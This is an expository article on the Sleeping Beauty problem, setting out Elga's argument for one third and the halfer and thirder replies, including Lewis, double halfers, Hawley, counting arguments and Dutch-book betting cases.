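# C. S. Jenkins's "Sleeping Beauty: A Wake-Up Call" and the argument for one third

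## The problem and Elga's argument for one third

"Sleeping Beauty: A Wake-Up Call" (2005), a short paper by the philosopher C. S. (Carrie) Jenkins, is part of the debate over the Sleeping Beauty problem. The problem is about how confident a person should be that a fair coin landed heads when she has lost track of what day it is. The debate grew rapidly after the philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) that the answer is 1/3. Those who agree with Elga are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. By 2017, the mathematician Peter Winkler had counted about a hundred articles on the question in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, and Ackermans was still trying to persuade the remaining halfers in *Sleeping Beauty* (2024).

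### The experiment and its origin

On Sunday some researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however the coin lands, talk to her for a few minutes, and put her back to sleep. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands tails, the researchers wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of the Monday waking. Beauty knows the whole plan in advance. When she wakes, nobody tells her what day it is, and a Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one. How strongly should she believe, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

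She could be in any of three situations, which the literature calls H1, T1 and T2:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Beauty wakes (H1) | Beauty stays asleep |
| Tails | Beauty wakes (T1) | Beauty wakes, with no memory of Monday (T2) |

As Elga points out, it is enough that Beauty believes the researchers have set things up this way. The puzzle doesn't depend on anyone being able to make the drug.

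Before Elga, Arnold Zuboff had devised examples of this kind in unpublished work. Robert Stalnaker, who first learned of them there, gave the problem its name. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) came to it separately in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, where they studied decision makers who forget, such as a driver who cannot tell whether he is at the first or the second exit of a highway. Their Example 5 has the structure of Beauty's predicament: chance picks one of two branches, one with a single decision point and the other with two, and the decision maker cannot tell any of the three points apart.

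Piccione and Rubinstein offer two rules for what he should believe about where he is. The first matches belief to the long-run share of visits that each point receives, which gives 1/3 to each. The second divides the chance of each branch evenly among the points on that branch, which gives 1/2 to the lone point and 1/4 to each of the pair. They adopt the first rule for their own purposes, but they call the second reasonable as well and say that they have no firm view about which is right. Both of the answers that philosophers would later disagree about had therefore appeared three years before Elga wrote. Elga added an argument for one of them that appeals neither to repeated trials nor to bets.

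### The ideas behind the argument

A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a die is fair has credence 1/6 that the next roll will be a six.

A *self-locating belief* is about where or when one is in the world, whereas most beliefs that probability theory deals with are about what the world is like. A traveller who wakes on a night train may know the timetable and still wonder whether it is three o'clock or four. T1 and T2 differ in the same way. In both, the coin landed tails and Beauty wakes on both days, so the history of the world is the same and only Beauty's present place in that history differs. David Lewis had suggested assigning credence to *centered* worlds, which are possible worlds (complete ways that things might be) with one person and one time marked in them. H1, T1 and T2 can then each receive their own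 credence.

*Conditionalization* is the standard rule for revising credences in light of new evidence. When a person learns E, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E, written P(A | E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). If she learns that the die came up even, her credence in a six should go from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3.

The narrow form of the *indifference principle* used here requires equal credence in situations that belong to the same possible world and feel the same to the person in them. For example, a patient might know that she will wake at noon and again at midnight in a windowless room, and that she will remember neither waking. When she wakes, she should give noon and midnight a credence of 1/2 each.

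The narrowness of Elga's principle matters because looser versions give different answers. In *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem*, the statistician Rosenthal (2008) applies several of them to Beauty's case. Heads gets 1/2 if credence is spread evenly over heads and tails, 1/3 if it is spread over the three possible interviews, and 1/4 if it is spread first over Monday and Tuesday and then over heads and tails within Monday. Elga avoids this problem because he applies indifference only to T1 and T2, which share the same facts about the world, including how the coin landed.

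Lewis's *Principal Principle* comes last. It requires credence to match the known objective chance unless one has evidence that bypasses the chance. A person who knows that a lottery ticket has one chance in a thousand of winning should have credence 0.001 that it will win, unless she has already seen the winning number.

### Elga's derivation

In the argument below, P stands for the credences that Beauty ought to have just after waking, before anyone tells her anything.

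1. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. So P(T1) = P(T2).
2. Given Monday, heads and tails are equally likely. So P(H1) = P(T1).
3. Beauty is certain that she is in exactly one of H1, T1 and T2. So P(H1) + P(T1) + P(T2) = 1.
4. Therefore each of the three is 1/3. Since Beauty is in H1 just when the coin landed heads, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Only the first two lines need philosophical argument, since the rest is simple arithmetic. Elga supports each of those two lines by imagining that Beauty learns something she does not actually learn.

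For premise 1, suppose someone tells her the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2 but can't tell which, so the indifference principle gives each a credence of 1/2. Elga takes her credences after the news to equal her conditional credences before it, so P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2). That is, P(T1)/(P(T1) + P(T2)) = P(T2)/(P(T1) + P(T2)). The denominators are the same, so P(T1) = P(T2).

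For premise 2, suppose instead that someone tells her it is Monday. That leaves only H1 and T1. Elga holds that her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair. As before, her credence after the news should equal her earlier credence conditional on that news, so P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

It may not be obvious that a Beauty who knows it is Monday should have credence 1/2 in heads. If the coin was tossed on Sunday night, one might suspect that something in her situation hints at how it landed. Elga responds that the researchers could toss the coin first and follow the result, or wake Beauty on Monday regardless and then toss it to settle whether she also wakes on Tuesday. She wakes on Monday either way, so they don't need the result until Monday night. Her wakings follow the same pattern under both procedures and feel the same to her, so Elga concludes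 that her credence in heads should be the same too. He therefore assumes, without loss of generality, that the researchers toss the coin after the Monday waking and that Beauty knows this.

With the late toss, a Beauty who hears that it is Monday is thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. The Principal Principle applies about as clearly here as it could, and it is the natural basis for Elga's step, though he doesn't cite it by name. Beauty knows that she will wake tomorrow if and only if the coin lands tails. Elga replies that this is irrelevant because tomorrow's waking is an effect of the toss, and she has not observed it. Winkler thinks the late toss makes any answer other than 1/2 hard to defend at this point, though Lewis defended a different answer in his reply to Elga.

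The late toss also helps to show why Beauty's credence in heads should differ from 1/2 before she learns what day it is. When she wakes, it may be Monday, in which case the coin has yet to be tossed and heads has an even chance, or Tuesday, in which case the coin has already landed tails. Any credence she gives to Tuesday therefore lowers her credence in heads below 1/2.

Rosenthal turns this observation into a short argument against 1/2 that needs no indifference principle. Beauty's credence in heads is P(Monday) × 1/2 + P(Tuesday) × 0, which equals half of P(Monday). If she gives Tuesday any credence above zero, her credence in heads is below 1/2. For example, if she thought Tuesday only 10 per cent likely, she should give heads 45 per cent. Premise 2 therefore rules out 1/2, and premise 1 only fixes how far below 1/2 the answer lies, by making Tuesday exactly 1/3 likely. A halfer can't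 defend 1/2 by rejecting only the indifference step. She has to reject either premise 2 or the inference from what Beauty would believe on hearing "it is Monday" to what she now believes conditionally on its being Monday.

### The plain case for one half

Some people resist the argument for 1/3 because the case for 1/2 looks at least as simple. On Sunday Beauty knows that the coin is fair, so her credence in heads is 1/2, and nobody disputes that. She also knows then that she will wake at least once, however the coin lands. When she wakes, she finds out nothing that she did not already expect, and without relevant new information she should not change her credence. So her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Rosenthal, who ends up a thirder, reports that this was his first reaction.

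### Elga's two lessons

Elga grants that Beauty gets no new information when she wakes, though some later thirders have said that she does learn something. By new information he means evidence that rules out possible worlds which her earlier evidence had left open. Beauty was certain all along that she would wake on Monday, and she may even have known precisely what waking would feel like. She has not suffered a mental mishap either, since on Monday morning she has not yet had the drug. Elga still holds that her credence in heads ought to drop from 1/2 to 1/3. The first lesson he draws is that a perfectly rational person can undergo such a change without new information or a mental mishap.

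Elga attributes the change in her credence to a change in how her own place in time bears on the coin. Suppose that on Sunday she is unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02. Her credence in heads is 1/2 on either supposition, so the uncertainty makes no difference. When she wakes on Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence has to be a weighted average of the two, and with Elga's weights it is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. This is a good account of why Sunday and Monday differ, but it will not persuade a halfer who rejects premise 2, which supplies the 1/2 in that sum.

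The same drop in credence conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In a weak form, the principle says that anyone who is certain that she will have credence x in a claim tomorrow, with no new information and no mishap in between, should have credence x in it today. On Sunday, a thirder Beauty is certain that she will have credence 1/3 in heads on Monday. Reflection therefore requires her to have credence 1/3 on Sunday, even though she knows the coin is fair. Halfers take this as a reason to reject 1/3, while Elga, who credits Ned Hall with noticing the conflict, takes it as a counterexample to Reflection.

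Winkler gives a reason to side with Elga here. In Fred's town, a siren sounds at 7:00 sharp whenever snow closes the school. Fred wakes long before that, has no clock, and thinks a snow day 50 per cent likely. As the silence continues, he begins to suspect that seven has passed, and his estimate of the chance of a snow day falls. Suppose that by 6:59, going by his sense of time alone, he would think it equally likely that seven has or hasn't passed. Silence rules out one of the four combinations, "after seven and a snow day", and the remaining three are equally likely, so his estimate is 1/3. The siren never sounds before seven, so Fred knew in advance that he would hear nothing up to 6:59 and that his estimate would be lower by then. Yet he has lost no memories and seems perfectly sensible.

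Winkler traces the failure to the fact that Fred cannot tell when 6:59 arrives. If Fred asks instead what he will think once it is light enough to see his dresser, a moment he can recognize, the expected value of his estimate is 1/2 again. Beauty likewise cannot tell when it is Monday. If she is a thirder, her credence in heads returns to its Sunday value of 1/2 once somebody tells her. This does not prove that 1/3 is right, but it greatly weakens the objection from Reflection, because people who merely lack a watch also violate the principle.

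Elga's second lesson concerns decision theory, the general theory of rational belief and choice. Lewis had asked what happens to decision theory when centered worlds replace ordinary possible worlds, and had answered "Not much." Elga replies that the change raises a new question about how a rational person should update her beliefs as her position in time changes. His paper leaves that question open.

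## Jenkins's paper and the disputed premises

Carrie Jenkins, who wrote "Sleeping Beauty: A Wake-Up Call", is a professor at the University of British Columbia whose research interests include a priori knowledge. The paper and *Grounding Concepts* (2008), a book on arithmetical knowledge that Tennant (2010) reviewed, both appeared under the name C. S. Jenkins. Neither the paper nor an abstract was available for this account, so nothing below attributes an argument or an answer to Jenkins, and the journal and page numbers are unconfirmed. Winkler's survey of the controversy does not list the paper.

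The attacks on Elga's derivation are much better documented. It has three steps that a halfer might reject. The *indifference premise* makes Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails. The *Monday premise* gives heads a credence of 1/2 once Beauty hears that it is Monday. The *updating step* takes her credence after that news to equal her conditional credence before it. David Lewis rejected the Monday premise, the so-called double halfers reject the updating step, and Patrick Hawley rejects the indifference premise. Their numbers differ as follows:

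| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, after "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Hawley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

### Lewis's two thirds

Lewis answered Elga within about a year, in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga* (2001). He accepts the plain case for one half, and H1 is the only situation in which the coin lands heads, so P(H1) = 1/2. He also accepts the indifference premise, so he splits the remaining half evenly between the two tails situations, which gives P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4.

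*A Little Reflection about the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2023) arrives at the same three numbers and suggests that thirders misuse indifference by treating all three wakings as equally likely. This may be true of some thirders, but not of Elga, who applies indifference only to the two tails wakings, which are also equally likely on the paper's own figures.

Now suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. T2 drops out, and ordinary conditionalization gives

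P(heads | Monday) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Lewis accepts this result, even though the chance of heads is 1/2 and his own Principal Principle would ordinarily require Beauty's credence to match it. The principle has an exception for evidence that bears on the outcome other than through its chance, and Lewis holds that "it is Monday" is evidence of this kind. Beauty learns something about the future, which is that she is not now in it. She can now rule out that this is the Tuesday waking, which happens only if the coin lands tails.

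Thirders and Lewisian halfers agree that the news should raise Beauty's credence in heads, because it rules out a situation in which the coin has landed tails. They disagree about where her credence starts. Thirders think it rises from 1/3 to the known chance of 1/2, while Lewisian halfers think it starts at 1/2 and rises above that.

That is hard to accept if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. Suppose Beauty hears what day it is and then talks to the researcher holding the coin. They both know that it is Monday and that the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed. The researcher's credence in heads is surely 1/2. Lewis's Beauty has credence 2/3, and it is difficult to say what she knows about the coin that the researcher doesn't. She has ruled out being in T2, but the researcher knew that all along.

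Winkler gives an everyday version of the case. Half the people who take a new sleeping pill sleep through the night. The other half wake once in the dark, go back to sleep and forget it by morning. Bob takes the pill and wakes in daylight. Everyone who takes the pill wakes in daylight, whether or not it worked, so one would expect his credence that it worked to stay at 1/2, but Lewis's reasoning raises it to 2/3.

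The shift to 2/3 also weakens the halfers' objection that thirders violate the Reflection Principle. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, points out that if the researchers always tell Beauty on Monday what day it is, Lewis's Beauty knows on Sunday that she will soon have credence 2/3 in heads however the coin lands, yet she keeps her credence at 1/2. Thirders can reply to the objection that Beauty doesn't know what day it is when her credence is 1/3, but Lewis's halfer can't make the same reply, because his Beauty knows it is Monday when her credence is 2/3. Conitzer adds that Draper and Pust turned this predictable shift into a pair of bets on which she is sure to lose.

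A newer objection uses only principles that Lewisian halfers accept. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams, and that her credence in heads while dreaming is 1/2. When the researchers wake her and she updates on having been woken today, her credence in heads falls below 1/2. Two further assumptions about her dreaming credences bring it to exactly 1/3. A Lewisian might reply that a dreamer has no credences worth updating. Lewis's position still has supporters, including Wolfgang Schwarz, whose recent defence Ackermans also answers, but the 2/3 is hard to accept and many halfers have looked for a way to avoid it.

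### The double halfers' way of updating

Double halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 after she hears that it is Monday. They agree with Elga about the second credence, but deny that we can infer from it her earlier conditional credence in heads given Monday, which is 2/3 on their numbers, as it is on Lewis's. Staying at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday therefore seems to violate conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, and double halfers need to say what should replace it.

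They have some room to do so, because the standard rule already has trouble with beliefs about time. Meacham's *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (2008) borrows an example from Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Hitchcock. You watch a clock that you know is accurate, and it reads 6:00. You are certain that it is 6:00, so your credence that it is 6:01 is 0. A minute later, you should be certain that it is 6:01. Conditionalization can't produce this change, because it only removes possibilities, so a credence of 0 stays at 0. Everybody in the debate therefore needs some revised rule for centered worlds.

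Meacham compares two candidates. *Centered conditionalization*, which he attributes to both Elga and Lewis, treats all centered worlds alike. It removes those that the evidence excludes, adds any new ones, and rescales the total credence to 1. *Compartmentalized conditionalization* first divides credence among the possible worlds that the evidence leaves open, in proportion to the person's prior credences in them. It then divides each world's share among the places in that world where she might be.

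The two rules give different results for someone who has two possible worlds, A and B, and two possible positions in each, all with credence 1/4, and who then learns that one of the positions in A is not hers. Centered conditionalization gives 1/3 to each of the three remaining positions, so her credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the compartmentalized rule, her credence in A stays at 1/2, all of it on the one position left there. Meacham pictures credence as water. The centered rule has one pool, and the compartmentalized rule has a pool with inner walls, so squeezing one cell raises the level only in that cell, unless the cell disappears altogether.

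When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, but both the heads world and the tails world remain possible. The 1/4 she had assigned to T2 therefore goes to T1, and heads and tails stay at 1/2 each. Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle had proposed essentially the same rule in 1993, as Meacham acknowledges. Haig (2015), in *Sleeping Beauty in a grain of rice*, describes the idea as updating beliefs about the world first and beliefs about one's place in it second.

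Other double halfers stay closer to conditionalization. Bostrom (2007) calls his position a hybrid model and stresses that it only appears to break with the rule. Ioannis Mariolis, in *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2014), argues that hearing "it is Monday" is not evidence for the event "H1 or T1" in the sense that probability theory requires. Beauty's credence in heads after the news is then 1/2 while her conditional credence is 2/3, and the two don't have to match. Yet Mariolis lets Beauty condition in the ordinary way when she hears that the coin landed tails, so his argument depends a good deal on why learning the day should work so differently from learning how the coin landed.

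Halpern gives a more familiar reason for distinguishing the two probabilities. The probability of heads given that it *is* Monday can differ from the probability of heads given that Beauty *learns* it is Monday. If the researchers mention the day only sometimes, and their choice depends on the coin, then hearing the day also gives her evidence about the coin. The point is sound in general, but as Winkler replies, it doesn't affect Elga's argument if Beauty knows in advance that they will tell her the day, because she then hears "Monday" exactly when it is Monday.

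### A skylight and two coins

The compartmentalized rule looks natural as long as Beauty learns nothing but the day. It behaves strangely once she can see anything else. Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, puts a skylight in her room. On any day the weather is in one of *n* equally likely states, independently of the coin and of the weather on the other day. Beauty wakes and sees, say, drizzle. She now knows something about the world that she didn't know on Sunday: that she wakes at least once during the experiment while it is drizzling. This is more likely if she wakes twice. Given heads its probability is 1/n, and given tails it is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)². Updating on it gives

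P(heads | at least one waking in drizzle) = n / (3n − 1).

With only one kind of weather the answer is 1/2. With two kinds it is 2/5, with ten it is about 0.345, and it approaches 1/3 as *n* grows. Real wakings differ in many small details, such as the shadows on the ceiling, the traffic outside or how hungry Beauty feels, so a halfer who updates like this will end up very close to 1/3 in any realistic version of the experiment, and will keep 1/2 only if Beauty is certain that both wakings would be exactly alike.

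Dorr thinks it is obviously wrong that the weather should matter, and extends the case to show why. Suppose Beauty wakes with her eyes closed, in a state that would be the same on both days, and knows that she will open them in a moment. Under the rule, her credence in heads is now 1/2. She also knows that it will fall towards 1/3 as soon as she looks up, whatever the weather is. But if every possible observation would justify the lower number, it is unclear why she needs to look.

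Conitzer found an even simpler case. It is aimed at what Rachael Briggs named the Halfer Rule. This rule assigns zero probability to every world that the evidence rules out and rescales the other probabilities in proportion. Meacham's rule treats whole worlds in the same way. In Conitzer's case, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart.

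| | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | sees tails | sees tails |
| Tuesday | sees heads | sees tails | sees heads | sees tails |

Each column has a probability of 1/4. Suppose Beauty wakes and sees heads. The Halfer Rule eliminates only the last column, so the other three get 1/3 each. The coins match in just one of those three, so her credence in a match drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3, even though seeing one fair coin seems to give her no information about whether the other matches it. If she sees tails, the same reasoning eliminates the first column and again gives 1/3.

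So she knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will be 1/3 at every waking, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. Conitzer then lets the researchers tell her the day shortly after she has seen the coin. If she saw heads and learns that it is Monday, two columns remain, and her credence in a match returns to 1/2. The same happens if she learns that it is Tuesday. Before she is told, she therefore has credence 1/3 while knowing that either answer would take her to 1/2 and that she is not about to lose any memories. This is a far worse failure of Reflection than anything in the thirder's position, where Beauty's not knowing the time can at least explain the failure. Thirder reasoning avoids the problem because Beauty sees heads in four places in the table, and two of them are in the column where both coins land heads, which makes her credence in a match 2/4, or 1/2.

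Conitzer considers a better rule that a halfer could adopt, in which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. If both coins landed heads, such a draw is certain to show heads, and if they differ it shows heads half the time. When she sees heads, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2 that the coins match, as it should. The rule also deals with Dorr's skylight, since a randomly drawn waking is no more likely to be drizzly after tails than after heads.

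The random draw creates a problem for double halfers, though. Suppose Beauty applies it to the original problem and hears that it is Monday. Given heads, the draw is certain to be a Monday, and given tails it is a Monday half the time. Her credence in heads becomes (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3, which is Lewis's answer. A double halfer who wants to use the draw for coins and weather therefore needs a reason not to use it for dates. Conitzer notes a different problem, which John Pittard discovered. The same approach can lead two participants who share all their information to different credences, a consequence Pittard accepts.

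Michael Titelbaum (2012) challenges the double halfers' claim that their credences follow the chances. He uses a variant of the story to show that even they can't match the chances for every proposition about a coin toss. Suppose the researchers toss the usual coin on Monday night and a second coin, which has no effect on the experiment, on Tuesday night. When Beauty wakes, she considers whether *today's* coin lands heads. It does in H1, it doesn't in T1, and in T2 there is an even chance. On the double halfers' numbers, her credence in heads is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2), or 5/8, though she knows the coin is fair. On Elga's numbers, it is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 1/2.

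None of this proves that Beauty must update as Elga assumes. A double halfer could accept one of these consequences, or find a rule that nobody has yet formulated. But the position was appealing because it kept credence in line with chance and avoided predictable shifts, and it does worse than the thirder position on both counts once the story includes a second coin.

### Certainty that it is Monday

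Rejecting the indifference premise is harder than it looks, because Rosenthal's argument still applies. Beauty's credence in heads is half her credence that it is Monday, however she divides her credence in tails between T1 and T2. Rejecting the premise seems the mildest way to avoid the answer of one third because principles of indifference have a bad reputation.

*Sleeping beauty should be imprecise* argues that Beauty's evidence is too incomplete to warrant any precise credence, and that her credence in heads should cover the whole range from 0 to 1/2. The halving relation gives the same range if her credence in Monday can be anything from 0 to 1. This offers little support to halfers, since 1/2 is only the upper end of the range.

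To get exactly 1/2, Beauty has to give Tuesday no credence, as Hawley (2013) proposes. The best arguments for 1/3 all assume that Beauty should be unsure what day it is when she wakes on Monday. Hawley denies this and holds that she should be certain on each waking that it is Monday, which makes P(H1) and P(T1) both 1/2 and P(T2) zero. The proposal is consistent with the Monday premise. It is also consistent with conditionalization, because she learns nothing new when told that it is Monday. It satisfies Reflection too, since her credence is 1/2 on both Sunday and Monday.

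This view has some support. On Sunday Beauty was certain that her next waking would be on Monday. When she wakes then, she has not yet had the drug, her memory is intact, and nothing she sees suggests that she has forgotten a day. Elga also asks what she should believe when she is *first* awakened, and at that point Hawley's Beauty correctly believes that it is Monday.

If the coin lands tails, however, she wakes again on Tuesday just as certain that it is Monday, and she gives heads an even chance although the coin has already landed tails. She can't easily correct the mistake. If someone tells her that it is Tuesday, conditionalizing requires dividing by her prior credence in Tuesday, which is zero, so it gives her no new credence. She also knew on Sunday that there was an even chance she would wake on Tuesday certain of the wrong day.

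A case of Arntzenius's, which Meacham retells, bears on whether an intact memory is enough. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If he goes by sea, the guardians will replace his memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and he is certain of this as he travels through the mountains. Once he arrives, it seems his credence in heads should fall to 1/2, although nobody has touched his memory, because he would remember the same journey if the coin had landed tails. Beauty on Monday morning is in much the same position. Her memory is sound, but she knows it would seem equally sound to her on Tuesday.

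## Counting awakenings and betting on the coin

Many people reach 1/3 without Elga's derivation, by counting awakenings or by asking how Beauty should bet. Both arguments look simpler than his, but each needs an extra premise that a halfer can reject.

### A thousand runs

Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times. They can expect roughly these numbers:

| | Runs | Wakings |
|---|---|---|
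| Heads | 500 | 500 |
| Tails | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share that go with heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |

According to the long-run argument, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 at any waking, because a third of her wakings follow heads and she cannot tell one waking from another.

Nobody disputes the table, but it contains two ratios, and the count doesn't determine which one Beauty should use. The answer is 1/3 if she should think of her situation as one waking out of 1,500, and 1/2 if she should think of it as one run out of 1,000.

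Adding more awakenings after tails makes the choice between the halfer's and thirder's answers more vivid but does not settle it. In *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008), Groisman imagines that the researchers wake Beauty on every day of a year after tails and on only one day after heads. The thirder's answer for heads becomes 1/366, and Groisman thinks 1/2 is much harder to defend here. A halfer may instead find 1/366 harder to defend, because it would make Beauty more than 99 per cent sure, merely on waking, that a fair coin had landed tails.

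Franceschi (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland*, objects that the long-run argument treats a single experiment as a repeated one. He compares the experiment to an urn whose contents depend on a fair coin. The urn holds one red ball after heads, and one red and one green after tails. The probability of drawing red is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. But if we fill 1,000 such urns and pool the balls, we get about 1,000 red and 500 green, which suggests a probability of 2/3. Franceschi thinks the pooling is the mistake, because the red ball after tails always comes with the green one. The two are therefore parts of a single object, and we may not add them to the heads balls as if all were of one kind. He says the same of the two wakings after tails.

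A thirder can answer that Beauty's question is about *this* waking, and that tails gives her two occasions to ask it even if the experiment happens only once. Things that always come in pairs can still be counted separately. If half the deliveries at a clinic are twins, two-thirds of the babies are twins, and a woman who knows only that she was born there should think it 2/3 likely that she is a twin. This answers Franceschi's point about pairs, but the clinic has many deliveries, while Beauty's experiment has only one coin toss.

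Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, works out how much that matters. In a single run, the share of wakings that follow heads is either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so its expected value is 1/2. In two runs the share is 1 after two heads, 1/3 after one of each, and 0 after two tails, so its expected value is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 5/12. For three runs it is 31/80. If *k* of *n* tosses land tails, there are n − k heads wakings among n + k wakings in all, so the general formula is

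expected share = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ C(n, k) × (n − k)/(n + k), with *k* running from 0 to *n*.

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/3. These are also the credences of a halfer who divides her credence first among the possible sequences of tosses and then evenly among the wakings in each sequence. So if Beauty went through a thousand runs and never knew which one she was in, halfers and thirders would give almost the same answer. For a single run, Burock's average is 1/2 because it gives each run the same weight however many wakings it contains, and a thirder will say that this assumes the halfer's answer. Burock's average also makes Beauty's credence depend on how many other runs the researchers have planned, which is about as odd as letting it depend on the weather in Dorr's skylight case.

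### The price of a ticket

Now suppose that at every waking somebody offers Beauty a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. What is the most she should pay for it? At price *x*, she gains 1 − x after heads. After tails she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2x. She breaks even on average when

0.5(1 − x) = 0.5(2x),

which gives x = 1/3. If a person's credence in a claim is the price at which she would just be willing to buy such a ticket on it, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3.

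But Beauty can do this calculation on Sunday, and the 0.5 on each side is her credence in heads then, which everyone agrees is 1/2. The price is lower than 1/2 because she buys twice as many tickets after tails. A halfer can therefore agree that 1/3 is the right price but deny that it is Beauty's credence on waking. Arntzenius's *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002) is associated with this reply, which holds that acceptable odds can differ from credence because Beauty makes the bet twice on tails. Similarly, if someone offers you even odds on heads but doubles the stake whenever the coin lands tails, the bet is bad even though you both know the coin is fair.

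Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), look for cases in which the bettor can't see the change in stake. In one, a trickster swaps everybody's money for perfect forgeries if a coin lands heads. Someone then offers you a bet on heads. You should refuse, since you can only lose real money or win fake money, but your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

Their other case is closer to Beauty's. After tails, you receive two real offers to bet on heads at even odds. After heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another, in an unknown order. You experience two offers either way, so you learn nothing about the coin. Your current offer could be the first or second after tails, or the real or hallucinated one after heads, and each possibility has a probability of 1/4. With a stake of *s*, accepting is worth −s, −s, s and 0 respectively, or −s/4 on average.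 You should therefore bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, even though your credence is 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb then replace the hallucination with dreamless sleep, which turns the case into Beauty's, and conclude that we can learn nothing about her credence from her betting odds.

That last step is harder to justify than it looks. In the hallucination case, the probability of heads given that the offer is real is (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3, so the right odds do match a credence, the one conditional on there being a bet. Beauty knows that the offer in front of her is real, so a thirder will say that 1/3 is simply her credence. The halfer has to deny that sleeping through Tuesday is like hallucinating on Tuesday in this respect, and then the example lends less support to the halfer's view.

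### Hitchcock's Dutch book

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the bettor's own credences make each bet acceptable. Hitchcock uses one to argue for 1/3 in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004). On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if the coin landed heads. If Beauty is a halfer, she considers all these prices fair, and a small discount would make her want every ticket.

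| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −15 | +15 |
| Monday ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday ticket | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A thirder refuses the waking tickets at that price. For 10 she wants a ticket that pays 30 on heads, which would leave her 5 ahead after heads and 5 behind after tails. In general, if each waking ticket gains 2*x* on heads and loses *x* on tails, and the Sunday ticket loses *y* on heads and gains *y* on tails, her totals are 2*x* − *y* after heads and, with two waking tickets, *y* − 2*x* after tails. These can't both be negative. Bradley and Leitgeb reject Hitchcock's conclusion but agree that 1/3 is the only credence that protects Beauty from a sure loss if she bets by her credences.

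The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker who has seen the coin. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker sleep when Beauty sleeps and take the same drug. To illustrate the point, Hitchcock gives an unfair book against thirders. On Sunday Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way. But this works only if something stops the bookmaker from selling her the second ticket again on Tuesday. If he did sell it again, she would gain 5 after tails instead of losing 5. Also, if Beauty knew that the offer came only on Mondays, she would learn the day from receiving it, return to a credence of 1/2 and decline.

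In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, but they have a different worry about his Dutch book.

### Two linked choices

Hitchcock's Dutch book works only if Beauty buys the tickets offered when she wakes, and whether a halfer buys them depends on how she thinks about her other waking. A *causal decision theorist* considers only what her present choice causes. An *evidential decision theorist* values an act by what she should expect given that she performs it. If the coin lands tails, Beauty's two wakings are exactly alike, so her choice now is excellent evidence of her choice on the other day.

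An evidential halfer therefore reasons that if the coin landed tails, buying now means buying on both days, at a loss of 20. If it landed heads, she gains 10. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she declines and the book fails. For the ticket that pays 1 on heads, the highest prices that the different Beauties should accept are:

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
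| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/5 |

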